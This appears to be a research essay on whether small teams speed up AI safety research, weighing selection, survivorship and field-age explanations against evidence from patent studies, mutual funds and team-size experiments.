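Some questions may be easy only for a while after a new model appears, and only for people who can use it. Quick results would then depend on access to models, regardless of team size. An analysis posted in 2026 addressed part of this question with 521 AI safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. Its author reasoned that if safety research needs the most advanced models, results should appear soon after those models do, and that otherwise the delays should be long and irregular.

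The analysis scored how much each result depended on advanced models, but did not measure the delays. Of the 477 items it could score, 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model. Another 157 (33%) benefited from more capable models but did not need the best ones, and the remaining 307 used older or weaker models or none. A language model did the scoring. When the analyst scored ten items by hand, five scores matched the model's and five differed by one step on a four-step scale.

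Most of these results, then, did not depend on a new model, although the study could not cover unpublished work inside the laboratories, where such dependence is probably highest. Emergent misalignment seems to fit this pattern. The version of GPT-4o used for the replication in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is dated August 2024. If the original team used the same version, the experiment may have been possible for up to six months before anyone published it, needing only someone to think of it.

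Access to models was associated with more citations. Papers with at least one author from a frontier laboratory made up 36% of those with known affiliations, and about 30% of them were highly cited, compared with about 16% of the others. The comparison probably understates the attention small groups receive, because citation databases miss many research posts. The laboratories' famous names and large audiences may also explain some of the difference. Some of their papers have only three authors, so this is not a direct comparison of large and small teams.

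The analysis can't show whether access predicts speed better than team size does, because it doesn't include the number of people on each project or when work began. It gives some reason to expect that access helps a result get noticed, but little reason to think that most quick results depended on access.

### Whether small teams make fields young

Supporters of small teams can respond that team size affects which problems a team works on. A large team has a plan, shared tools and staff whose skills suit its current subject, so changing topics is harder for it than for four people, who can drop a topic in a week. If small teams open new subfields because they are free to leave crowded ones, field age mediates the effect of team size on speed.

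In the example with 200 people, suppose that moving someone from a large team to a small one raises their chance of working in a new subfield from 20% to 80%. Average output then rises from 1.4 results a year to 2.6, and team size has caused the whole increase. An analyst who compared teams only within subfields of the same age would find no effect.

Singh and colleagues see their findings as support for the view that small teams disrupt. In the creation stage, papers combined topics about 30% further apart than in their shuffled baseline, and their authors had worked in 16.9 fields over their careers, against 7.9 for authors in late decay. But the early authors had also written about twice as many papers, 55 against 27, so both groups covered roughly one field for every three papers. The early authors may have been more inclined to change fields, or they may have covered more fields just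 because they wrote more papers. The study's data also can't show whether small teams chose to work in new fields or were the only teams available there.

Large teams that entered a subfield early and small teams that entered late would help to settle this, because they are exceptions to the usual link between team size and age. If the large early teams do as well per head as small teams that started at the same time, easy problems are a better explanation than size. If the small late teams still beat large teams in the same mature subfield, an early start can't be the reason.

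These comparisons of speed could show that size has no direct effect, but not whether small teams are better at finding new subfields. Testing that would require counting how often people in small and large teams moved into a new subfield, including unsuccessful moves. The count should be per person, because there are so many small teams that one of them will usually enter a new subfield first by chance.

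AI safety has a few cases of each kind. Redwood Research began working on AI control early and was well funded. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists about $32 million in grants to it from 2021 to 2023, though these paid for all its work, not only AI control. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team far more, 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but disbanded it after ten months, when its leaders left. The team's record is therefore weak evidence of what a large team could have done in four years.

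Some small teams have entered subfields late. Interpretability had been growing for four years by 2024, when, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, founders started a record 24 safety organisations, many of them specialist groups of one to five people. Several of the 24, including Goodfire, Transluce and Simplex, work on interpretability. The record may partly reflect more thorough data collection for recent years. Even so, small teams were clearly willing to enter a crowded subfield, which weakens the idea that they are small only because their subfields are new. Comparing their results per head with those of larger interpretability teams over the same years would test whether easy early problems explain their speed, but the paper's list of events records their founding and not what they produced.

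## What studies of firms and investment funds show about size and skill

Nobody has measured output per person for interpretability teams of different sizes, but economists have had similar figures for companies since the 1960s. They divide the number of patents a company is granted, which patent offices publish, by its spending on research and development (R&D), which large American companies report. Small firms look more productive than large ones by this measure, and economists have spent decades asking how much of the difference comes from size.

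### Patents per research dollar

*Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches 1998), a survey first published in 1990, reports estimates for 1,498 American manufacturing firms in 1976. Among firms that spent less than $2 million a year on R&D, those with twice the spending had only about 36% more patents (an elasticity of 0.44, meaning that 1% more spending went with 0.44% more patents). Among firms that spent more, those with twice the spending had slightly more than twice the patents (an elasticity of 1.04). Patents per dollar therefore fell with the size of the research programme up to about $2 million and were roughly constant above that. If a researcher with equipment cost $50,000 a year at the time, $2 million would have paid for about 40 researchers.

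The estimates depend heavily on method. Griliches showed four standard ways of fitting a curve to the same firms. Two implied that large programmes were less efficient, and the other two implied the opposite. The methods differ in the weight they give to large firms, small firms and firms with no patents. When he allowed separately for firms with no patents, the elasticity for the larger firms fell from 1.04 to 0.8.

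The bigger problem is that the small firms in the sample were all publicly traded, and few tiny companies go public.

| Employees | Firms in the data | All firms in comparable industries | Share in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 24 | 16,000 | 0.15% |
| 10 to 99 | 301 | 14,300 | 2.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 952 | 9,000 | 10.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 1,267 | 1,900 | 67% |

If stock traders take an interest in a company with nine employees, it has usually done something remarkable, and a good patent is a likely reason. Griliches had no information on the firms missing from his sample, so he couldn't correct for this selection effect.

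*Who Does R&D and Who Patents?* (Bound, Cummins, Griliches and colleagues, 1982) addresses one of the two ways survivorship bias can enter such data. Of its 2,595 firms, 132 came from a file of companies that had dropped out of the main records through merger, bankruptcy and the like, so a company that was trading in 1976 and failed two years later could still count. But no file could include the small companies that never attracted investors, which are the equivalent of the safety teams that fell silent.

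Bound and colleagues called their finding about small firms "highly tentative", partly because they compared a single year's patent applications with the same year's spending. Suppose a small firm spends $400,000 in 1975 and $100,000 in 1976, when it applies for a patent on the earlier work. Based on 1976 alone, it looks five times as productive as it was over the two years. A large firm has many projects at different stages, so these timing mismatches mostly cancel out.

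Small firms also do research that doesn't appear in their accounts. Griliches cites an Italian study in which 36% of the inventors in firms with fewer than 100 employees worked in production or quality control, against 11% in firms with more than 1,000. These inventors' patents are counted, but their time isn't recorded as R&D. Clancy, in *Big firms have different incentives*, adds that large firms may overstate their R&D, because they can afford the specialists and paperwork needed to claim as much as possible for tax purposes. A small firm may also pursue patents harder because its survival depends on them, so it could have more patents without having more inventions.

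Griliches thought that selection and these differences in recording and patenting accounted for most of small firms' apparent advantage. He saw little evidence that research is less efficient in giant firms than in medium-sized ones, though he noted that studies using other measures disagreed. His data can neither confirm nor rule out an advantage for very small firms. The lack of an effect among larger firms didn't surprise him. He wrote that if size did slow research, firms could avoid the problem by splitting into divisions.

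Unrecorded work is probably a serious problem for safety teams too. In his follow-up of grants, Nuño Sempere suggested that people often pursue a direction unpaid before they get funding. Suppose four people work half-time without pay for six months, then work full-time on a six-month grant and publish. They have put in three person-years, but the grant record shows only two, which overstates their output per person-year by half. Large laboratories have less of this hidden work because they pay people from the start.

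Studies that follow the same firm over time may reduce selection bias, but they can understate how much patents respond to R&D. Griliches reported such studies, in which patents rose by only about 23% to 52% when a firm doubled its R&D. He doubted that this showed research becoming less efficient as firms grow, because most R&D money goes to development, which produces few patents and whose budgets vary widely from year to year. If half the variation in a firm's spending is unrelated to invention, the measured response of patents will be about half the true one. Comparing a researcher's years in small and large teams carries the same risk, because the comparison relies entirely on changes in team size, and errors in recording those changes make the effect look smaller.

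### Which engineers work in small firms

Firms also differ in the people they get for their research spending. In 1994 Todd Zenger, in *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D*, proposed that small firms do better because they can reward good work more accurately. He tested this with data from 912 current and former engineers of two large high-technology companies. The results generally supported him. Small firms tied pay more closely to performance, attracted and kept engineers with more ability and skill, and got more effort out of them.

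Part of the reason is that small groups can reward individual effort more. If a group shares its bonus equally, a member who earns the group an extra $10,000 keeps $2,500 in a group of four and $250 in a group of forty. Slacking is also easier to spot in a small group. If one person does half as much work, output falls by 12.5% in a group of four, which a manager will probably notice, but by only 1.25% in a group of forty, which could have many other causes. If a large firm pays everyone on the same grade about the same, an engineer who knows she is better than her colleagues has good reason to move to a smaller one.

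If Zenger is right, talent is mainly a mediator here, because small firms can offer better rewards, which attract better people. The extra effort is a separate benefit that would appear even if the firm kept the same staff.

The sample probably makes small firms look better than they are, though. Everyone in it had worked for one of two large companies, so it leaves out small-firm engineers whom no large company would hire. A decade later, Zenger and Lazzarini (2004) tested the same idea on R&D engineers in Silicon Valley and around Route 128 near Boston, and still described the origin of small firms' advantage in innovation as poorly understood.

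A much larger body of data suggests that small firms attract weak people as well as strong ones. In *The Small Firm Effect and the Entrepreneurial Spawning of Scientists and Engineers*, Elfenbein, Hamilton and Zenger (2010) asked why scientists and engineers in small firms are far more likely than those in large firms to start companies. According to *Ability, Experience, and Entrepreneurship*, an early summary of the project by Elfenbein and colleagues, the data came from US National Science Foundation surveys. One panel surveyed roughly 40,000 people four times, two years apart, and another surveyed 15,000 people six times. Foss (2008), in *Spawning*, a commentary on a draft of the paper, reports that about two-thirds of the companies that American scientists and engineers started between 1995 and 2001 had founders who came straight from firms with fewer than 100 employees.

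The draft used people's pay in their previous jobs as a sign of ability. Founders and the staff of small firms came disproportionately from the top and the bottom of that scale. The researchers called the people at the bottom "misfits", who might have no option but to work for themselves. In the early summary, high earners were more likely than others to join start-ups, defined as firms less than five years old. They were also somewhat more likely to join small firms in general, but the people who joined those firms looked more like the misfits. So a firm's newness may attract able people more than its size does. Most small safety teams are new as well as small, so both could attract able people, and a comparison with older and larger laboratories would not separate the effect of newness from that of size.

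The published paper weighed four explanations for why small firms produce so many founders:

- People who want autonomy choose small firms and later choose to work for themselves. The evidence supported this.
- Able people choose small firms because the pay follows performance, or because the skills that matter there also matter to a founder. The evidence supported this too.
- People with little to lose are readier to leave. This had a modest effect at most.
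- Small firms teach people how to run a company. People with experience in small firms did better in the early stages of their own ventures, and the benefit may be largest for the ablest.

The first two explanations are self-selection, and only the last involves the small firm changing the person. The researchers found some truth in all three. *Reconciling theories on why employees of small firms are more likely to become entrepreneurs* (King, Ganco and Starr, 2024) reports that researchers still disagree about how to interpret the pattern.

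Roach and Sauermann (2022), in *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?*, found a better way to separate selection from experience. They surveyed 2,394 science and engineering doctoral students at American universities, before any employer could have changed them, and again in their first industrial R&D jobs. They asked what kind of employer the students wanted and used the ranking of each student's department as a rough measure of ability. More able students were more likely to join young start-ups, and most likely if they had said they wanted that kind of job. The usual theory predicts that the most able will instead go to large companies, which have better equipment, stronger colleagues and higher pay.

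Students' preferences determined who applied to start-ups, and the start-ups then made offers to the most able people in a large pool of interested applicants. Those who joined earned about 17% less than comparable people in established firms, and the gap was widest for the most able. This casts doubt on pay as a measure of talent, because people who accept less money for work they like will look less able than they are. Some of the workers the earlier project ranked at the bottom may belong higher up.

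Lower pay matters as much to a funder as talent does. If a start-up employee produces as much as someone at a large firm and costs 17% less, the funder gets about 20% more work per dollar. Small safety teams may have a similar advantage because large AI developers can pay more.

How much of this is due to size depends on what the students liked. Start-ups tend to have little hierarchy, a lot of autonomy and varied work, which are hard to keep as an organisation grows. They also work on new technology, which a large company can do too. A laboratory that splits its existing staff into small groups gets none of the sorting at first, but it could get the extra effort Zenger described if it lets each group keep the rewards of its own work. Non-profits in safety research have no profits to share, so the reward would mostly have to be credit, and a researcher is easier to notice among four authors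 than among forty. None of these studies tested whether credit works as well as money.

### Money that follows skill

In the studies of engineers, talent tends to collect in small organisations, which can make size look harmful when it isn't, whereas among investment funds it tends to collect in large ones. This can hide a real disadvantage of size. A mutual fund pools money from many people, and its managers invest it. An active fund tries to beat a benchmark such as a stock-market index. A fund's size is the amount of money in it, so a fund can grow tenfold without hiring anyone. Large size could still hurt, because a manager with ten good ideas and ten times the money has to buy far more of each share, which pushes up its price, or move on to worse ideas.

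In 2004 the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green worked out what would happen if this were true and investors knew it. Suppose a manager's skill is worth a percentage points a year above the benchmark on the first dollars invested, and each extra billion dollars costs b points. With S billion in the fund, the return above the benchmark is

a − bS

Investors put money into a fund while its return above the benchmark, a − bS, is positive and take it out when it is negative, so the fund settles at a size of S = a/b. With b = 1, a manager whose skill adds 4 points (a = 4) ends up with $4 billion and one whose skill adds 2 points ends up with $2 billion, and both funds then match the benchmark.

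The better manager would beat the benchmark by 2 points if the fund were cut to $2 billion, but someone who compared the two funds at their current sizes would conclude that neither size nor skill makes any difference. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021) explain in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* that funds that do well in one period seldom keep it up, and that many researchers put this down to luck. Berk and Green suggested instead that the managers were skilled but that the money their success attracted used up their advantage.

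Something similar could happen in AI safety if research leaders with good records attract grants and staff, because the best leaders would then run the larger teams. A plain comparison of small and large teams would then understate the advantage of staying small, as it did for the imaginary researchers Ana and Ben.

### Comparing a fund with itself

Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, studied data on more than 3,000 American mutual funds from 1979 to 2011. They controlled for skill by giving each fund its own fixed effect, as the citation studies did for authors, so they compared each fund only with itself.

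But this creates a new error, because a fund grows when it has been lucky. Suppose size has no effect, and two equally good funds start with $100 million each.

| | Lucky fund | Unlucky fund |
|---|---|---|
| Size at the start of year 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Return above the benchmark in year 1 | +10% | −10% |
| Size at the start of year 2 | $150 million | $50 million |
| Return above the benchmark in year 2 | 0% | 0% |

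The lucky fund and the unlucky fund each did worse in the year when they were larger. Compared with itself, each fund seems to lose 10 points for an extra $50 million, but the difference comes only from a year of good or bad luck followed by an ordinary year.

A research group is in the same position if a funder triples its budget after a celebrated result. When ordinary years follow, people may blame the growth for a decline that happened only because a lucky run ended.

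Pástor and colleagues removed the error by measuring a fund's return and size in each month against the fund's averages from that month onwards. They then used only the part of the fund's size that they could predict from its earlier history. Luck in later months can't have influenced that history, so it can no longer produce a false link between size and returns.

Every method gave a negative relationship between a fund's size and its returns, but the estimates free of these biases were not statistically significant. The clear result was that as the total amount of money in active funds grew, it became harder for each fund to beat the benchmark, whatever its own size. Managers also seemed to have become more skilled over the period, but growing competition offset their extra skill.

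The test may have been too weak to detect an effect of size on individual funds. If investors move money quickly, as Berk and Green assumed, they keep erasing the differences in returns that a researcher would need to see. The same three economists later judged the evidence that size hurts individual funds to be robust.

When more investors compete for the same mispriced shares, each fund finds fewer of them. Similarly, a crowded subfield may leave fewer easy questions for each team. An analyst who recorded only team size might therefore attribute a slowdown to the team's growth when the field's growth caused it.

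### Funds on either side of a rating

Reuter and Zitzewitz looked for something that changes a fund's size for reasons unrelated to its manager's skill. They used the star ratings published by Morningstar, a research company, because many investors choose funds by their stars. Morningstar ranks the funds in a category by past returns, adjusted for risk, and gives the top 10% five stars and the next 22.5% four.

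The method is regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. In a category of 1,000 funds, the one in 100th place gets five stars and the one in 101st place gets four. Their past returns might differ by a hundredth of a point. A difference that small is luck, so the two managers should be equally good on average. The managers of the 20 funds on each side of the cut-off should also be about equally good on average.

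The researchers next check that the star ratings affect how much money the funds attract. Suppose the funds in both groups of 20 averaged $1 billion before the ratings came out, and a year later the five-star funds average $1.3 billion while the others are unchanged. The cut-off has then made the five-star funds $0.3 billion larger on average without making their managers any better. If the two groups had stayed the same size, the researchers could not have used them to study the effect of size.

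They then compare later returns. If the five-star group beats the benchmark by 0.2 points and the four-star group by 0.5, the extra $0.3 billion has lowered returns by 0.3 points, or one point per billion. If both beat it by 0.5 points, size has had no effect. The New York researchers did the same kind of division to turn lottery wins into an effect of attending a small school. In practice, funds just above the cut-off also have slightly better records than funds just below it, so researchers fit a line to the returns on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

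A study needs far more than 40 funds to detect a true difference of 0.3 points in yearly return. If a fund's yearly return above the benchmark typically varies by 5 points, luck alone will typically produce a gap of about 1.6 points between two groups of 20. With 2,000 funds in each group, that gap falls to 0.16 points. Researchers can reach samples that large by combining many categories, years and cut-offs.

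Reuter and Zitzewitz found that higher ratings significantly increased the size of funds, but that the extra size had a negligible effect on returns. They had reported the same result in a 2010 working paper, where they also concluded that the harm size does to returns could explain little of why good performance doesn't last. This makes luck a more likely explanation for most star performances than skill that stopped producing high returns once a fund grew too large.

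Their estimate describes funds close to a cut-off that grew by the amount an extra star brings, so it can't be used to predict what would happen to a fund that became ten times larger. It also assumes that a star affects returns only through size. If managers become more cautious once they have a fifth star to lose, the comparison mixes the effect of that caution with the effect of growth. Still, it is the closest evidence in this section on what growth does to a team whose skill stays the same, and it shows almost no effect on returns, whereas the usual account predicts a loss.

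### Results that arrive every month

The finding carries over poorly to research, because a fund uses extra money to buy more shares, while a laboratory uses it to hire more staff, who then have to talk to each other. The methods are more useful, but they depend on data that fund researchers can take for granted. Funds report their returns every month in a unit that everybody accepts, and standard databases keep the records of closed funds, so economists can include the failures.

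Comparing groups just above and below a cut-off is harder for safety research than for investment funds. An investigator could find a cut-off in the scores that a funder gives to applications, and the teams on either side would be about as similar as the funds were. But after a year, each fund has twelve monthly returns, while a safety team may have one preprint whose importance nobody can judge yet. If a four-person team below the cut-off got no money and broke up, there may be no output to study, and the investigator would have to trace its members one by one to find out what they did instead.

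## What happens when team size is assigned by experiment

Economists had to look for a rating cut-off because nobody assigns money to investment funds at random. Team size is easier to randomize. An experimenter can recruit a few hundred people, put them at random into teams of different sizes and give every team the same task. Strong people then can't gather in the small teams, and no team gets an easier problem than another. The experimenter also knows every team that started, so the teams that do badly stay in the average. Only chance can still distort the comparison, and its effect shrinks as the number of teams grows.

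Random assignment also leaves out any benefit small teams get from attracting good people, so these experiments come closest to measuring what a laboratory head would gain by splitting existing staff into smaller teams.

### Teams of 1 to 32 on a crisis map

Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) ran the experiment with the widest range of team sizes, reported in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*. They recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. There were 47 teams, counting each of the 18 people who worked alone as a team.

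Each team had one hour and the same 1,567 Twitter messages about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012. Teams searched for messages reporting damage, such as a washed-out bridge, and recorded each event's type and location on a map. Teammates could see each other's entries and use chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise themselves. They were paid only for the time they were active, at $6 to $15 an hour depending on the team's results.

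The researchers checked every event that any team had reported and found that 49 were real. They scored each team on precision, the share of its reported events that were real, and recall, the share of the 49 that it found. The final score (F1) is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For example, a team that reported 30 events, 24 of them real, would have a precision of 80%, a recall of 49% and a score of 0.61.

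Total output rose with team members' combined hours, up to the largest teams. Output per person seemed to be highest for people working alone and to fall as teams grew, though the flattening of the curve was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.15).

One reason was that people in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. Mao and colleagues estimated effort by counting each person's actions and weighting them by how long each kind of action usually took. People in the largest teams also moved to easier work, spending about half as much time classifying events, which takes thought, and about 50% more time filtering messages, which can be as simple as clicking to delete one. Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing, and it happened even though the workers knew that the researchers were monitoring them and that idle time was unpaid.

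Output per head may fall partly because the easy events run out. Suppose 20 of the 49 events take three minutes each to record and the other 29 take twelve. One person working for an hour records the 20 easy events. Four people working for an hour have 240 minutes between them, so they finish the easy events in 60 minutes and record 15 hard ones in the other 180. They record 35 events in total, fewer than nine per head, even though each works as hard as the person alone and they lose no time to coordination. The same could happen to a large safety team that finishes the easy questions in its area and moves on to the hard ones.

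For a fairer comparison, the researchers drew people at random from the 18 who had worked alone and combined their reports into imaginary teams. Small imaginary teams generally beat real teams of the same size. But the imaginary teams did best at about eight person-hours and then got worse, while real teams kept improving. Real teams of 16 or 32 averaged 0.535, compared with 0.348 for imaginary teams of 16 or more.

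The pools contained more of the real events at every size, but also everyone's mistakes. If three people working separately put the same bridge in three different villages, the pool contains one real event and two false ones. Members of a real team can see the disagreement and settle it.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, any pool of 16 or more drawn from 18 people contains nearly the same people each time, so the large teams were in effect compared with a single group. Second, nobody edited the pools. An hour spent removing duplicates and contradictions might have closed much of the gap, and a laboratory whose staff work separately would normally have someone to do that.

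Many workers in the larger teams complained afterwards that there were too many people to coordinate and that a smaller team would have been more effective. They were probably right about output per head, but they were wrong about total output. Accounts from people who have worked in both kinds of team are one of the main sources of the belief that small teams are faster, but in this case workers' impressions of large teams were a poor guide to what those teams produced.

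The experiment also had a small survivorship problem. Of the 280 people assigned, 22 dropped out. A team of 32 that lost three members stayed in the data, but a solo worker who quit was removed from it. Three of the 21 solo workers quit, and counting them as zeros would lower the solo average by a seventh. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between team sizes, so this probably matters little.

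A more serious limit for the question about safety teams is the small sample of six teams of four and four teams of 32. With so few teams, a direct comparison would probably detect a difference only if it were about two standard deviations, a very large effect. The researchers also did not pool their teams of four, so they did not compare one team of 32 with eight teams of four, the choice a laboratory head faces.

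### When three people beat one

Whether a group helps also depends on how hard the task is. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* with a puzzle about assigning students to rooms. Each student values each room differently, and the aim is to maximize the total value while obeying rules such as "B and E must be neighbors". The paper's easy example has six students, four rooms and two rules, while the hard one has 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

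In the first phase, 1,200 people solved puzzles alone, which gave the researchers a measure of each person's skill. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 828 of them either to work alone or to join a group of three that communicated by text chat, with a similar mix of skill in both conditions. Everybody did five puzzles, from very easy to very hard, with up to ten minutes for each.

The researchers compared each group with three separate people, only one of whom would be given the puzzle. A manager could choose that person in four ways: at random, or by picking whoever had earlier scored highest, been fastest or been most efficient (score divided by time taken).

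Groups' solutions were slightly better than those of a person picked at random and slightly worse than the best scorer's, whatever the difficulty. Groups were faster than either only on the harder puzzles, and on the hardest they were as fast as the fastest individual. They were less efficient than the selected individuals on easy puzzles and more efficient than all of them on the hardest.

The website recorded every move, so the researchers could see where the time went. Groups produced a first solution faster at every level of difficulty. They then lost time by continuing to explore after finding their best solution and by taking longer to agree to submit. These losses were about the same for easy and hard puzzles, but the time groups saved in reaching their best solution grew with difficulty. Groups also submitted something worse than their best solution about 14% of the time, compared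 with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggested giving one member the authority to decide when to stop.

Research is harder than any of these puzzles, so the result suggests that a few people working together should reach an answer sooner than one person alone. But efficiency here ignores the number of people, and a group of three that takes as long as one person uses three times as much labour. To match the output per head of people working separately, the group would have to finish the hardest puzzle, which took about six minutes on average, in roughly a third of the time an individual needed. Matching the fastest individual falls far short of that. A laboratory would therefore do better to put three people together on a single urgent question, but if it had three equally important questions, it would get more done by giving one to each person.

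### One person with AI and two without

How one person's results compare with a pair's may change when AI does some of the work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Procter & Gamble. The journal version analyses 791 staff, who spent a day in mid-2024 developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair combined one person from research and development with one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know the conditions rated the proposals from 1 to 10.

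| | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Pair | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

Adding a second person raised the average quality of a proposal by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 6%, when people worked without AI, but by almost nothing when they worked with it. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it.

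Pairs were more likely than individuals to produce a proposal in the top 10%, and the paper emphasises the large gap between pairs with AI and individuals without it. But a pair uses two people. If two people with AI had worked separately, each with a 7.7% chance, the chance of at least one reaching the top 10% would have been 14.8%, almost exactly the same as for the pair. Without AI, two people working separately would have had an 11.3% chance, against 9.5% for a pair. The figures for people working separately assume that one person's success is independent of the other's, which may be wrong if both rely on the same AI model.

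They also assume that the company would recognise the better proposal, which isn't guaranteed. Each participant or pair chose one of five initial ideas to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, and pairs using AI did so about 37% of the time. Both rates are better than the 20% expected by chance, but a company that let its staff work separately would need good judges of their proposals.

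Pairing also added a second kind of expertise along with a second person. The gain from pairing came from staff who regularly developed new products. Among other staff, pairs without AI did no better than individuals. The random assignment also had a small flaw, because the researchers moved people whose partners didn't turn up to an individual condition. People working alone ended up with about two years more experience at the company, on average, than people in pairs. Adjusting for this and other differences raised the estimated gain from pairing without AI from 0.24 to 0.31.

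AI use is now a possible confounder in comparisons of small and large teams. If people working alone used AI and pairs didn't, the individuals would produce better proposals (+0.37 against +0.24), and an observer who looked only at team size would conclude that working alone is better. The effect could be large in AI safety, where a paper with three authors may rest on work by many AI agents, as in the study on Anthropic's blog. Team sizes from different years are also hard to compare, because four people in 2026 have much better tools than four people in 2021. These improvements have already dated the exact figures from Procter & Gamble, which the researchers advise treating as a guide to the direction of the effects.

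Other experiments mainly vary access to AI rather than team size. In the first experiment of *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), 435 professionals and students worked in 122 teams of three to five. Some teams had no AI, some shared one connection to ChatGPT and some had one for each member. This design can show what AI adds to a team, but not whether the team should have been smaller.

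### Software developers who got their choice

All of these experiments prevent people from choosing how they work. Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, measured the effect of that choice. They recruited 1,040 developers from TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, and gave them ten days to write an algorithm for NASA that selects the contents of a spacecraft's medical kit, trading weight and volume against the risk of having to abandon a mission.

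Developers worked in virtual rooms of twenty, where they competed either as individuals (the competitive regime) or in four teams of five (the cooperative regime). The writers of the best code in the whole tournament could win $1,000 and a chance to watch a Space Shuttle launch, and some rooms also had their own $1,000 prize.

Developers who like competing alone may also be the best ones, so Boudreau and Lakhani had to separate preference from skill. They ranked everybody by TopCoder rating, which depends on past contests, and paired developers with adjacent ranks, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on. They randomly put one of each pair in a "sorted" group and the other in an "unsorted" group.

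The researchers asked only the sorted developers which regime they preferred, and gave it to them. Each unsorted developer was put in the same regime as their counterpart. If the 101st developer on the list asked to compete alone, the 102nd had to compete alone too. In each regime, the sorted and unsorted developers therefore had the same range of skill, but only the sorted developers had chosen to be there.

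| Average hours worked over ten days | Sorted by preference | Unsorted |
|---|---|---|
| Competing alone | 14.92 | 6.60 |
| In a team of five | 11.57 | 8.97 |

Getting their choice more than doubled the hours of developers who competed alone and raised the hours of those in teams by 29%.

Among developers who chose whether to work alone or in a team, those working alone put in 3.35 more hours than those in teams, but among developers who had no choice, those working alone put in 2.37 fewer. Observers of real laboratories see only people who chose, so they would conclude that working alone makes people work harder, while the developers who had no choice suggest the opposite. Skill may differ between those working alone and those in teams, so neither gap cleanly measures the effect of working alone. But the mix of skill in each arrangement was the same whether or not developers had chosen it,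 so skill can't explain why the gap changed direction. The shift of 5.72 hours came from self-selection by preference, which a study could easily mistake for an effect of team size.

Preference may not account for all of it. An Innovation Growth Lab summary of what appears to be the competitive half of the experiment lists 264 developers who said they preferred to compete, about half of those asked. Roughly half of the unsorted competitors should then have liked competing too. If they had worked 14.92 hours, the unsorted average would have been about 7.5 hours even if the other half had done nothing, but it was only 6.60. The shortfall could be chance, but it is more likely that being asked for a preference, and then getting it, made the sorted developers more committed. A researcher who chooses to join a small team also gets this benefit, so it is part of self-selection in real life.

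The effect on results is much less certain than the effect on hours. Cockburn (2012), in *Comment on "The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers"*, pointed out that the developers reported their own hours. He suspected that very skilled people would be less likely to admit to spending 200 hours on a problem than to claim they had solved it in 90 minutes. The number of solutions submitted showed the same pattern but a smaller effect. The original chapter did not examine whether the sorted developers wrote better algorithms. Cockburn also noted that many participants put in less than an hour. If those who gave up did so because they disliked their regime, part of the effect reflects who chose to take part.

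### Hours, set tasks and strangers

These experiments lasted between ten minutes and ten days, while a safety project usually takes months. Short experiments probably make large teams look worse than they are, because people need time to find out who is good at what. Mao and colleagues were puzzled that their teams gained so little from specialising, and thought an hour might have been too short. Cockburn had watched randomly assigned teams of business students for several years. Most organised themselves quickly, but few gained much from combining their different strengths without considerable effort and practice. But a one-hour team has no hiring, managers or weekly meetings, which are among the things people complain about when a laboratory grows. Leaving these out favours large teams.

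Tasks set by the experimenter can also bias the comparison in either direction. They favour large teams by taking away small teams' freedom to change topics. The crisis map favours large teams too, because 1,567 messages are easier to divide among 32 people than most research is. But laboratory puzzles are simpler than research, and Almaatouq and colleagues found that groups gain most on the hardest tasks, so the puzzles probably make groups look worse, at least compared with people working alone. In *Better together?*, a more recent experiment with the same kind of room puzzle, participants rated the mental effort of even the difficult version at only about 5 out of 9.

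Most of the teammates were strangers. They didn't know whose judgement to trust and had less reason to worry about letting each other down, so the experiments probably understate what an established team can do. The loss should be greater in larger teams, which have more unfamiliar colleagues. Mechanical Turk workers on an hourly wage may also slack off more than researchers who care about the problem, which would again make large teams look worse than they would in a research laboratory.

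Members of real small teams have usually chosen both their teammates and the size of the team. If the TopCoder result carries over, some of their speed comes from having made that choice, and they would work less hard if they had been assigned to the team. A laboratory head who divides forty people into ten groups without asking them is doing what the researchers did with their unsorted developers. Letting staff decide whether to join a small group could matter more than the group's size, although the people who stayed in the large group might then work harder too.

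## What study could separate team size from its rivals in AI safety

The experiments on team size used crisis maps, puzzles and product ideas rather than safety research. A study of safety researchers could test the competing explanations of small teams' apparent speed, because each leads to a different prediction.

| If the advantage comes from | Then | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Last year's top teams fall back | Follow the top teams for another year |
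| Self-selection | It vanishes when the same people work in larger teams | Compare researchers with themselves |
| Survivorship bias | It vanishes when the count includes every starter | Work from a list that someone made before the results came in |
| Easy early problems | It fades as a subfield matures, and large teams that arrived early share it | Compare teams of different sizes that entered a subfield together |
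| Size itself | It survives all four tests | All of the above |

Team size and its rival explanations probably both contribute to the small-team advantage, so the tests will shrink it more often than they remove it. Suppose small teams in the visible record produce 0.30 results per person, three times the 0.10 of large teams. Counting the small teams missing from that record lowers the small-team figure to 0.16, comparing the same researchers across team sizes lowers it to 0.13, and comparing teams within the same subfield lowers it to 0.12. Team size then accounts for an advantage of 20%.

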